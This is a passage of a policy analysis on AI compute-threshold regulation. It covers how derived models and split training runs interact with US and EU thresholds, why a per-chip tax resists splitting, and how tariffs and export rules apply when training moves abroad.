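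Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then new methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more valuable, and tripling its compute improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute did. Tripling post-training was also far less expensive, which made it the clear choice. If pre-training costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pre-training adds $400 million and tripling post-training adds $4 million.

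Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of improved post-training does as well as $200 million plus $2 million did before. On the H100 figures used earlier, $202 million buys about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and $22 million buys about 1.6 × 10^25. A model of the same quality would drop from above the American threshold to well below it, but would stay above the European one. These are not estimates of what OpenAI used, and Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten rests on limited data and varies between tests.

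This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked time, because larger models take longer to run through reinforcement-learning tasks and it would have needed more experiments and more good training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness against one of those models as a "big disaster".

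No American threshold was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which also suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to avoid one. OpenAI probably also increased the total compute it used to develop GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with experiments accounting for the increase.

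Other developers have different reasons for training with less compute. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said her company didn't have "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune. A regulator who saw only a low compute total couldn't tell whether a developer was short of chips, had a better method, or was trying to stay below the threshold.

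The compute saved by reasoning methods may also have been temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and every further increase would then require a lot of compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Cursor's split of compute fits this pattern, since the compute it added to the base model it took over was already several times what had been used to train that base.

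### Can a derived model pass the frontier?

A derived model can get very close to the frontier in one field, as Composer 2 did. The table compares its March 2026 scores with those of its base model and two leading models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. SWE-bench Multilingual tests fixing bugs in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests completing tasks on the command line.

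| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 on two of the three tests but trailed GPT-5.4 on all of them. Cursor ran most of these tests itself, and developers often report higher scores for their own models. Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. By that score, Composer 2 would barely improve on its base model on that test. OpenAI reports 75.1 for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench.

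Outside testing of Composer 2.5 was more favourable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents and first on a set of especially hard software problems. On that one set, a derived model did better than every frontier model in the comparison.

Several researchers have found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, which suggests that it can't take a model far beyond its base. If so, the base model should do about as well as the trained one when each gets many attempts at a problem and only the best attempt counts. Cursor checked this during Composer 2's training and found that the average score and the best-of-several score both rose. That suggests the model was finding solutions it couldn't find before,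 although the check used Cursor's own tasks and the company had an interest in the result.

Cursor's next step is better evidence of a limit, because the company that had got the most out of a borrowed base model chose to stop relying on one when it could get enough chips. Cursor said that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would use the computing infrastructure of xAI, now SpaceXAI. It then announced that the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the estimates above imply between 1.9 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that SpaceXAI has since launched Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That may or may not be the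 model Cursor had announced.

A company at the frontier can't find a better model elsewhere to build on. It also has better private base models than others can get, and it can apply the same post-training methods to them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* similarly argues that the largest companies can quickly adopt decentralised methods whenever they offer an advantage. A chain of companies could in principle get around this by training the same model in turn. If A, B and C each add 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the final model has three times as much training as any of them paid for, and it might beat every model from a single run of that size. No documented chain has done so across general abilities.

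A developer that builds on or distils another company's model also depends on that company having paid for a large run and then shared the result. Moonshot could keep its next model private or change its terms. If many companies did that, developers without a large budget would have to work with older base models, which would fall further behind each year. They would still have the models already released, because anyone can copy the weights, and the leading open models take up only about a terabyte.

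For now, developers have a good supply of other people's models to build on. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to be widely available, without restrictions, less than a year after they appear. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 had brought Chinese AI to about the level of Anthropic's Fable models, so the next derived models may start from a much stronger base than Composer 2 did.

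This does little to weaken a compute threshold meant for monitoring the few most capable models, because their developers still have to carry out very large runs. It is a bigger problem if the legislature is worried about a particular ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, because a follower could reach that ability perhaps a year after the leaders, using little compute of its own and without splitting or hiding any training runs.

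## Why does splitting a run leave a per-chip tax unchanged?

Obligations jump at a compute threshold, so a developer near it can gain a lot by rearranging a run slightly. A per-chip tax rises by the same amount with every chip, so the tax on a run that needs 16,000 chips is the same whether they are in one building or four.

That is most of the argument. The algebra is still useful, because some versions of a chip tax would lose this property.

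### A jump and a straight line

Let x be the amount of computation in a run, x* the threshold, and K the cost of the duties above it, including staff, audits, delay and the risk of fines. The burden B on the developer is:

B(x) = 0 if x is at or below x*

B(x) = K if x is above x*

Suppose the law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and counts each part of a split run separately. A developer who wants to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP bears a cost K for exceeding the threshold in a single run, but avoids it with two runs of 6 × 10^25. If splitting costs S, in extra chip time or a worse model, the developer gains by splitting whenever K is greater than S. The developer could also shrink the run to 10^26 FLOP, and gains by doing so if K is greater than the value of the lost computation.

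Current laws add up the compute one developer uses across stages and sites, so this calculation mainly applies to runs split among unrelated companies and to any future rule that covers each site separately.

Now let x be the amount of chip time in a run and t the tax on each unit of it. The tax is:

T(x) = t × x

If the developer divides x into parts x₁, x₂ and x₃, the total tax is t × x₁ + t × x₂ + t × x₃ = t × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = t × x, the same as for the unsplit run. The developer still has to bear S, so splitting for tax reasons would be a mistake even if S were tiny.

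### What businesses do at a threshold

Economists have measured how businesses respond to notches, mostly by studying value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect from their customers. A British business must register for VAT once its yearly turnover passes a threshold, and it then owes VAT on all its taxable sales. With a threshold of £90,000 and a rate of 20%, a hairdresser who can't raise her prices owes nothing on a turnover of £89,000 but about £15,200 on a turnover of £91,000, less the VAT she can reclaim on her purchases.

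In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues studied more than 3.4 million turnover figures from the tax records of almost a million British companies from 2004 to 2015. They sorted the figures into £1,000 bands and fitted a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold, to estimate how many companies the nearby bands would have held if there were no threshold. The surplus below the threshold was 1.36 times the number expected in an average band, with a standard error of 0.20, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

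Not every company responds to the notch. On average, 43% of companies below the threshold had registered voluntarily, because registered companies can reclaim VAT on their purchases and their business customers can reclaim the VAT they are charged. Among companies with less reason to register voluntarily, the bunching measure was about 1.4 for the quarter of them with the most sales to consumers and 0.5 for the quarter with the fewest. An AI developer that would publish a safety framework anyway is in a similar position to the voluntary registrants, because crossing the compute threshold would add little burden.

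More recent figures show the same pattern. Official data obtained by Rosenbaum in *The VAT cliff edge* show 21,752 businesses in the £1,000 band just below the 2021/22 threshold of £85,000, and 10,096 in the band just above it. In *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold*, the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, expected the number of firms capping their turnover to rise from 23,000 in 2017–18 to 44,000 in 2025–26. The threshold is now £90,000, and in March 2026 a minister, Lord Livermore, told the House of Lords that bunching is an inevitable consequence of having a threshold (Parallel Parliament, *Small Businesses*, 2026).

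All of this is evidence of businesses staying small, or claiming to. Liu and colleagues found signs of some misreporting, but couldn't separate companies that really sold less from those that under-reported their sales. Japan, which introduced a 3% VAT in April 1989, offers better evidence of businesses splitting.

Japan let firms with yearly sales of up to 500 million yen calculate their tax as if taxable purchases were 80% of sales. They paid 3% of the remaining 20%, or 0.6% of sales. A firm whose purchases were actually 65% of sales would otherwise have paid 1.05%. At 500 million yen of sales, this saved the firm about 2.3 million yen ($15,000) a year, and a larger firm could multiply the saving by splitting into several companies. One producer of television advertisements reportedly split into four.

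Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, tested how common this was, using a yearly survey of about 14,800 corporations, made up of listed companies and their subsidiaries. He compared the distribution of company sizes in 1988 and 1990, adjusting for other changes in the economy, and found more companies below the threshold after the reform. He also estimated that the tax influenced the founding of 10.7% to 12.7% of the companies set up between July 1988 and March 1991. Much of the response came within a year and a half of the law taking effect.

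A gain of only $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to cause this, because splitting also cost little. Groups often separated their transport divisions, which already worked fairly independently. Japan had rules against artificial splitting, but a firm could easily get around them by adjusting the new company's financing, ownership or activities. For AI developers, the closest parallel is a law that counts each subsidiary's computation separately, because setting up a subsidiary is cheap compared with training across distant sites.

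Britain's rules against splitting a business to stay below the VAT threshold cover three categories of arrangement, which the tax authority, HMRC, sets out for its inspectors in *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*. A pub might put its drinks and food in separate businesses, a chain of launderettes might put each shop in a different one, or a series of companies might each trade until its turnover nears the threshold and then give way to the next. The launderettes resemble a training run divided among sites, and the series of companies resembles a run divided into stages.

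To decide whether a separation is artificial, HMRC must consider how closely the people involved are linked financially, economically and organisationally. It can then direct them to register if their combined activities, whether simultaneous or successive, would pass the threshold. This test would probably cover three subsidiaries training one model in turn, but it wouldn't cover three strangers, because they have no such links.

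American law bans structuring bank deposits to avoid reports, and it also requires banks to add up a customer's deposits from the same day. If somebody splits $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000, each below the reporting line, and makes all three on one day, the bank must add them together and file a report. If the depositor spreads them over three days, the bank may have nothing to report, and only the ban covers them. Congress needed both rules because a bank can add up deposits only over some fixed period, while a depositor can carry out a plan over weeks. The ban suggests that structuring was a real problem, although it isn't evidence of how common it was.

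A charge of 0.1% on cash deposits would need neither rule. It would come to $27 on one deposit or on three.

### Which taxes are proof against splitting and merging?

Let T(x) now be any tax on x chips, not necessarily a fixed amount for each. Splitting never lowers the bill if, for all x and y:

T(x + y) ≤ T(x) + T(y)

This condition on two parts extends to any number. For three parts, T(x + y + z) is at most T(x + y) + T(z), which is at most T(x) + T(y) + T(z).

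A tax can satisfy this condition and still reward merging. If every buyer needs a $1 million licence, for example, two buyers can save $1 million by purchasing their chips through one company. Merging never lowers the bill if the inequality runs the other way, with T(x + y) at least T(x) + T(y). For a tax to be proof against both, the two sides must be equal:

T(x + y) = T(x) + T(y)

Only a straight line fits this equation, as long as the tax never falls when x rises:

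1. Two chips must cost T(1) + T(1), three must cost 3 × T(1), and n chips must cost n × T(1). Chips come in whole numbers, so for a tax on chips the proof is already complete.
2. A tax could also apply to something divisible, such as computing speed. Half a unit must then cost half of T(1), because two halves make a whole. The same reasoning covers every fraction.
3. Some amounts, such as √2, aren't fractions. But √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, and the tax never falls as x rises, so the tax on √2 lies between 1.41 × T(1) and 1.42 × T(1). Closer fractions narrow the range until only √2 × T(1) is left.

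Writing t for T(1) gives T(x) = t × x. The table applies the two tests to four possible rules.

| Rule | Can splitting save money? | Can merging save money? |
|---|---|---|
| Burden K above a threshold | yes | yes, if both parts are above it |
| First 1,000 chips free, then $5,000 each | yes | no |
| $1 million licence plus $5,000 per chip | no | yes |
| $5,000 per chip | no | no |

A legislature might want to exempt the first 1,000 chips to spare universities and small firms, but the exemption would bring back the incentive to split. A company that bought 16,000 chips would owe $75 million, while sixteen companies that bought 1,000 each would owe nothing. The legislature would need rules on affiliates and people acting in concert, much like those in the threshold laws, and the tax would no longer be simple to enforce.

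Economists have published several versions of this result, mostly about dividing a fixed sum. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, considers whether a bankrupt firm's creditors can get a larger total payment by combining their claims or dividing them among subsidiaries. When a firm with $400 left owes four creditors $100, $200, $300 and $400, a method from the Talmud gives the largest creditor $125. If that creditor divides the claim into two claims of $200, each receives $87.50, for a total of $175. De Frutos proves that payment in proportion to the claim is the only rule under which creditors can never gain by splitting or merging, whatever the set of claims. She notes that the results also apply to taxation, where the government has a fixed sum to collect.

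*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) shows that the proportional rule still follows under weaker conditions. The rule only has to prevent gains from merging two claims into one or splitting one into two, hand out the whole sum, and meet a mild condition that excludes some mathematical oddities.

They also consider people who can shift income among themselves but can't create new people. In that case, a flat tax combined with a fixed payment to each person leaves a group nothing to gain by shifting income. That suggests a safer way to help universities than an exemption for each buyer. The government could tax every chip and pay each recognised university a fixed grant, however many chips it buys. This is safer because a developer can't create a university as easily as it can create a company.

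The version closest to AI chips concerns Bitcoin. "Miners" contribute computing power to the network, which pays each miner a reward that is, on average, proportional to their share of that power. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) examines other rules. Suppose rewards followed the square root of computing power, and two miners had four units each. Each would expect half the reward. If one of them split their power across four accounts with one unit each, that miner's expected share would rise to two-thirds, because four square roots of 1 add up to 4, while the other miner's square root is 2. The proportional rule is the only one that meets all the paper's conditions, which include paying out the whole reward and giving miners no reason to split or pool their power.

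Bitcoin miners pool their computers anyway, because the network pays each reward to a single winner and most people prefer a steady income to an uncertain one. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can stop risk-averse miners from wanting to pool or split, unless it pays nothing. But if the network paid every miner a guaranteed share instead of a chance at the whole reward, the proportional rule would again stop them from wanting to. A per-chip tax is a known amount on each chip, so buyers have no uncertainty to reduce by pooling or splitting.

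All three papers are about how to divide a fixed total. A per-chip tax instead fixes the rate, so the revenue depends on how many chips people buy. The short proof above covers a fixed rate directly, so the tax argument doesn't depend on extending a theorem from bankruptcy law.

A flat charge per chip is proportional to the number of chips but doesn't depend on how powerful each chip is. A manufacturer could therefore lower the tax on a given amount of computing by joining two processors and selling them as one. Nvidia's B200 already combines two large pieces of silicon in one package, for engineering reasons. Scaling the charge to a chip's speed would remove that advantage, because a chip twice as fast would carry twice the tax.

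### The tax on a run of 10^26 FLOP

Take a tax of $5,000 on each H100, and assume that the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and works for five years without a break. Assume too that buyers bear the whole tax, although a chip maker might cut its prices to protect sales. The $5,000 is only a round number. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time. That is about 69 million chip-hours.
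2. Five years contain 43,800 hours, so the tax comes to $5,000 / 43,800, or about $0.11 for each hour of use.
3. Multiplying the two gives about $7.9 million for the run.

Now suppose three companies train the model in turn, with the first doing half of the computation, the second 30% and the third 20%. Their shares of the tax are $3.96 million, $2.38 million and $1.59 million, which again add up to $7.9 million. The total is the same however the work is divided, even if there is a gap between stages, as long as the chips do other work during the gap.

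Now suppose one company trains the model at several sites, and each chip-hour achieves only 80% as much as it would at a single site because of idle time and lost quality. The run then takes about 87 million chip-hours.

| Arrangement | Chip-hours | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| One company, one site | 69 million | $7.9 million |
| Three companies in turn | 69 million | $7.9 million |
| Several sites at 80% efficiency | 87 million | $9.9 million |

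The buyer pays the tax when it buys the chips, and the hourly figure spreads that tax over their working lives. A developer that wants to finish in about six months has to buy around 16,000 chips and pay $80 million in tax. The run uses a tenth of the chips' working lives, so it accounts for a tenth of the tax, or $8 million. Buying 8,000 chips and training for a year would halve the tax due at purchase, but the run would use a fifth of the chips' lives and so account for the same $8 million.

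The tax on a run depends more on how heavily the chips are used than on where they are. If the chips sat idle half the time, the tax would be about $0.23 for each hour of use and $15.9 million for the run. If they lasted only three years, it would be $0.19 and $13.2 million. A developer can therefore lower its tax per operation by keeping its chips busy, because it gets more work out of each taxed chip, but splitting the run doesn't help it do that.

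These figures also allow an estimate of S. At $2 per chip-hour before tax, the extra 17 million chip-hours in the multi-site run cost about $35 million to rent, plus $2 million in tax. If a threshold applied to each site separately, splitting the run would save money only if the duties cost more than about $37 million. The current state duties seem unlikely to cost that much, but under a ban, K would be the value of the whole model.

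### Chips bought before the tax

A developer who already owns 16,000 H100s when the tax begins can train a model with 10^26 FLOP without paying any tax, while a competitor who buys the same chips afterwards pays $80 million in tax. Announcing the tax months in advance would also give developers a reason to buy early.

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, borrows a distinction from the economists Korinek and Lockwood between taxing the stock of computing equipment and taxing the flow of what it produces, such as tokens or images. A tax at purchase falls only on chips added to the stock. The government could instead charge $1,000 a year for every chip in use, old or new. The total would still be proportional to the number of chips, so splitting a run wouldn't reduce it. But the government would have to know where every chip was each year, and the chips already in circulation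 are the hardest to trace.

A per-chip tax tends to make training on old chips more expensive too, even though no tax is due on them. If the tax adds $0.11 an hour to the cost of new H100s, the rent for old ones will tend to rise, because customers don't care when the owner bought them. A developer that rents old chips may therefore pay more, with the extra going to the owner instead of the government. An owner that trains its own model on them gives up the higher rent it could have charged.

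Early buyers' advantage also fades. If the number of chips in use doubled every year, those bought before the tax would make up half the total after one year and a quarter after two. Splitting a run doesn't prolong the advantage. A developer could put its largest run on old chips and move its other work to new ones, but it would still have to buy the same number of new chips.

### Who pays along a chain of models?

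Three companies that train one model in turn bear the same total tax as one company would, but each bears only the tax on its own chips. In the example, the third company bears $1.59 million in tax and ends up with a model whose training incurred $7.9 million in total. Whether it also bears some of the earlier tax depends on what it paid for the model it started from.

If the first company sells its model, it can include the tax in the price. Albrecht objects to a tax on training because he expects it to cascade in this way through every product that uses the model, from drug discovery to accounting. Suppose each of the three companies sets its price 20% above its costs. The first company's $3.96 million in tax then adds $4.75 million to the second company's costs. By the time the third company sells to customers, the tax and the mark-ups on it have added about $12.2 million to prices, compared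 with $9.5 million for a single company with the same mark-up. The government receives $7.9 million in both cases, so with this kind of pricing, a chain costs customers more and doesn't reduce the companies' tax bill.

Unlike a per-chip tax, a tax on every sale would charge the early stages more than once. Suppose the first company sells its model for $60 million, the second sells an improved version for $100 million and the third takes $150 million from customers. A 1% tax on every sale would raise $3.1 million from the three companies, but only $1.5 million from a single company doing all the work. Textbooks cite this kind of tax as an incentive for companies to merge with their suppliers, although Onji notes that the economist Oliver Williamson thought taxes a minor consideration in such mergers. A per-chip tax is charged once on each chip, so it gives the three companies no reason to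 merge or to stay apart.

If the first company gives its model away, it can't pass its tax on to the firms that build on it. Suppose Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on taxed H100s. The 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in its two pretraining stages would have accounted for about $460,000 of tax. If a second firm then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens, that training would account for about $1,500, and the firm would pay nothing towards the $460,000. Moonshot would have to recover that money from its customers or accept a lower profit.

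A firm that builds on another developer's released model pays no tax on the chips used to train that model. The government loses no revenue, because it has already taxed those chips, and charging the firm for them again would be double taxation. The omission matters more if the tax is meant to make capable models expensive to obtain. A per-chip tax has no equivalent of the European rule that counts the computation behind borrowed weights, so the next developer can get a released model for almost nothing, however much tax its maker paid.

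Companies that add a lot of their own training pay a larger share of the tax. If all the chips had been taxed equally, Cursor would have paid roughly three-quarters of the tax on Composer 2 and about 85% of the tax on Composer 2.5, based on its share of the compute.

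## What happens to each instrument when training moves abroad?

The tax calculations so far used one rate for every chip in a run, but the rates can differ when a run crosses a border. If a developer keeps x₁ chips in a country that charges t₁ per chip and x₂ chips in a country that charges t₂, the total tax is t₁x₁ + t₂x₂. Dividing the chips among buildings in one country still doesn't change the total, but moving them to a country with a lower rate reduces it. With a tax of $5,000 per chip at home and none abroad, a developer with 16,000 H100s pays $80 million if it installs them all at home, $40 million if it installs half abroad, and nothing if it installs them all abroad.

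The location of the chips matters less for thresholds, because the duties they trigger mostly depend on the developer or its customers. A company that trains in another country usually keeps the same duties, except for a model it never offers to anyone.

### Where the thresholds apply

The EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based and wherever it trains the model. A Californian company that trains in Malaysia and sells access in France has the same duties as one that trains in France. Because it is based outside the Union, it must also appoint a representative there, unless its model is open-source and carries no systemic risk.

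A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the Union from its model's distribution. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the Union becomes the provider instead.

The definition of a frontier developer in California's SB 53 doesn't depend on location. A San Francisco company that trains a large enough model counts as one whether its chips are in Nevada or Johor. On paper, a company with no staff, office or customers in California counts too. But a Californian court could penalise that company only if it had some connection to the state, so in practice the law covers developers that are based in California or do business there.

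New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered only frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The March 2026 amendment seems to have kept that limit. Since deployment in New York is enough, a developer can't avoid the Act by training elsewhere unless it also gives up its New York customers.

A fine is a threat to a company with a business to lose. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. Neither power has much effect on a foreign developer that has no European revenue and has already released its weights for anyone to download.

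### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose a US developer trains a model in Malaysia with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own research. The model could still be dangerous, because someone might steal it or it might act in ways its developer didn't intend.

European law mostly doesn't regulate a model that its developer keeps private. According to the AI Act's recitals, a developer doesn't place a model on the market by using it for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Research towards a future product probably qualifies. The developer could also use the private model to generate training text for a smaller one and sell only the smaller one in Europe. As the distillation example showed, the computation used to train the private model doesn't count towards the smaller model's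 total, which could be far below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the smaller model if its capabilities warranted it.

In California, a large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Only the transparency report depends on deployment. New York's amended law follows California's closely, but its territorial limit leaves out a model that a company trains in Malaysia and uses only in San Francisco, though the law might apply if a few engineers worked on the model from Manhattan.

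| Law | Trained in Malaysia and sold where the law applies | Trained in Malaysia and used only inside a large Californian company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | covered | mostly not covered |
| California SB 53 | covered | covered, without a transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | covered | covered only if some development or use is in New York |

### One chip from Taiwan to Malaysia

Who pays a $5,000 tax on a single accelerator depends on where the government collects the tax. For example, Nvidia may design the chip in California, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may make it, a Malaysian company may install it in a data centre near Johor, and a US developer may rent it.

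If the United States collects the per-chip tax at its border, nobody pays it on a chip installed in Malaysia, because that chip never enters the United States. Malaysia could charge its own import tax, which the data centre's owner would pay and try to recover through the rent. But a country competing for data centres has little reason to do that.

A US tax on domestic sales gives the same result, because Nvidia sells to the Malaysian company outside the United States and the developer buys hours of computing rather than a chip.

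A tax collected at the factory would apply to the chip even when it is used abroad. TSMC would pay Taiwan $5,000 and add it to Nvidia's bill, and Nvidia would charge the Malaysian company more. The developer would end up paying about $0.11 more per hour, the same increase as in Texas, on the earlier assumption that the chip runs continuously for five years.

The United States could also tax the designer, so that Nvidia owed $5,000 for every accelerator it sold anywhere in the world. Again, the tax would be the same whether the chip went to Johor or Texas, but this time the revenue would go to Washington.

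| Where the tax is due | Who pays if the chip goes to Malaysia | Who pays if it goes to Texas |
|---|---|---|
| US border | nobody | the importer |
| Sale within the US | nobody | the seller or buyer |
| Factory in Taiwan | TSMC, to Taiwan | TSMC, to Taiwan |
| Designer in the US | Nvidia, to the US | Nvidia, to the US |

A charge on designers has a partial precedent. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Critics questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids any tax on "Articles exported from any State".

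That clause probably wouldn't protect a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, since that chip is never exported from an American state, but it could protect one that TSMC makes in Arizona and ships to Malaysia. A general tax on production, due before anyone decides where the chip will go, would be safer than a tax on foreign shipments.

A tax on designers would also have to cover companies besides Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia now accounts for 39% of the leading AI developers' agreements for future computing, down from over 80% in 2023–2025. Many of the alternatives come from American companies such as Google, which the United States could also tax, but it couldn't easily tax a Chinese designer such as Huawei.

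### The January 2026 tariff

The 25% duty President Trump imposed on 15 January 2026 is the closest real example of a chip charge that depends on destination. It applies to a narrow group of advanced accelerators, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) lists exemptions for US data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, most consumer and industrial uses, and the public sector.

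With these exemptions, the duty falls mainly on chips that enter the United States on their way to another country. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) reads the duty this way, and Reason calls it an export tax in practice. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can normally claim when they re-export goods.

Suppose the chip in the example is an H200 that costs $30,000. If TSMC ships it straight to Malaysia, nobody pays the duty. If Nvidia imports it into the United States first, the duty is $7,500. If the chip goes to a data centre in Texas, the duty is zero. This duty gives sellers a reason to avoid routing chips bound for other countries through the United States, whereas an ordinary import tax would give developers a reason to install chips abroad.

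The duty has applied to very little of the market. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid. At 25%, the duty on all of them would have been almost $36 billion.

An exemption based on use also requires the government to know how chips are used, which a per-chip tax is supposed to make unnecessary. Customs officers can count chips at a port, but they can't see what the buyer will do with them, so the proclamation lets the Commerce Department require certificates of end use. Even then, a buyer could honestly import a chip for use in Texas and move it to Malaysia two years later. The government would need to track the chip for years to apply the exemption correctly.

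The administration has spent months considering a wider tariff. The Commerce Department was due to update the president on the data-centre chip market by 1 July, but it still hadn't published the review by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). POLITICO reported that month that officials had privately indicated the exemptions might end, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

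The wider chip tariff had still not appeared by late November, as the Taiwanese government noted in 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. The administration proposed separate tariffs on 14 economies that month, but Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports that chips and servers are on the exemption list. The January duty and its data-centre exemption therefore still seem to be in place.

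Taiwan has already negotiated its terms for a wider tariff. Its companies would pay no duty on chips within a quota and at most 15% outside it. The quota is 2.5 times a company's American manufacturing capacity while it is building new plants and 1.5 times once they are finished. Reason describes the 2.5 figure as a multiple of planned capacity, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a multiple of current capacity. The difference is large for a company that has just started building, because it has planned capacity but no output yet.

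Unlike most tax-free allowances, this one wouldn't reward a company for splitting up. If a manufacturer split in half, each half would have half the capacity, so their quotas would add up to the original one. Merging could save money, though, if one company had unused quota and the other had imported more than its quota.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies have shown that a developer can use chips it can't legally import. US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China and to companies headquartered there, but those companies could still rent the same chips abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) mentions Southeast Asian data centres in particular.

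NDTV Profit reports that the US government accused Moonshot AI, which made the Kimi K2.5 model that Cursor built on, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and that the company reportedly looked for access in Europe too. The Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November.

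The scale of this rental business is harder to establish. The share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore billing addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began, and in July 2025 the company stopped publishing the figure. A billing address doesn't show where the chips went or who used them, so the increase is weak evidence about Chinese rentals.

Data centres in the Gulf have grown with American permission. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, 35,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly five weeks. A US developer could train an important model in the Gulf,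 but only because the US government had allowed the chips to be exported there.

### The American rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, extended them to rented computing in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

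A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

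This cluster threshold is very low. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was more than 100 times higher.

BIS also anticipated splitting. The limit applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one operator rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is 900 and the licence requirement applies. If the company instead rents the 900 chips from three operators that don't know about one another, the sites might still count as linked once they train one model together. But the rule depends on what suppliers know, and no operator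 would see the whole arrangement.

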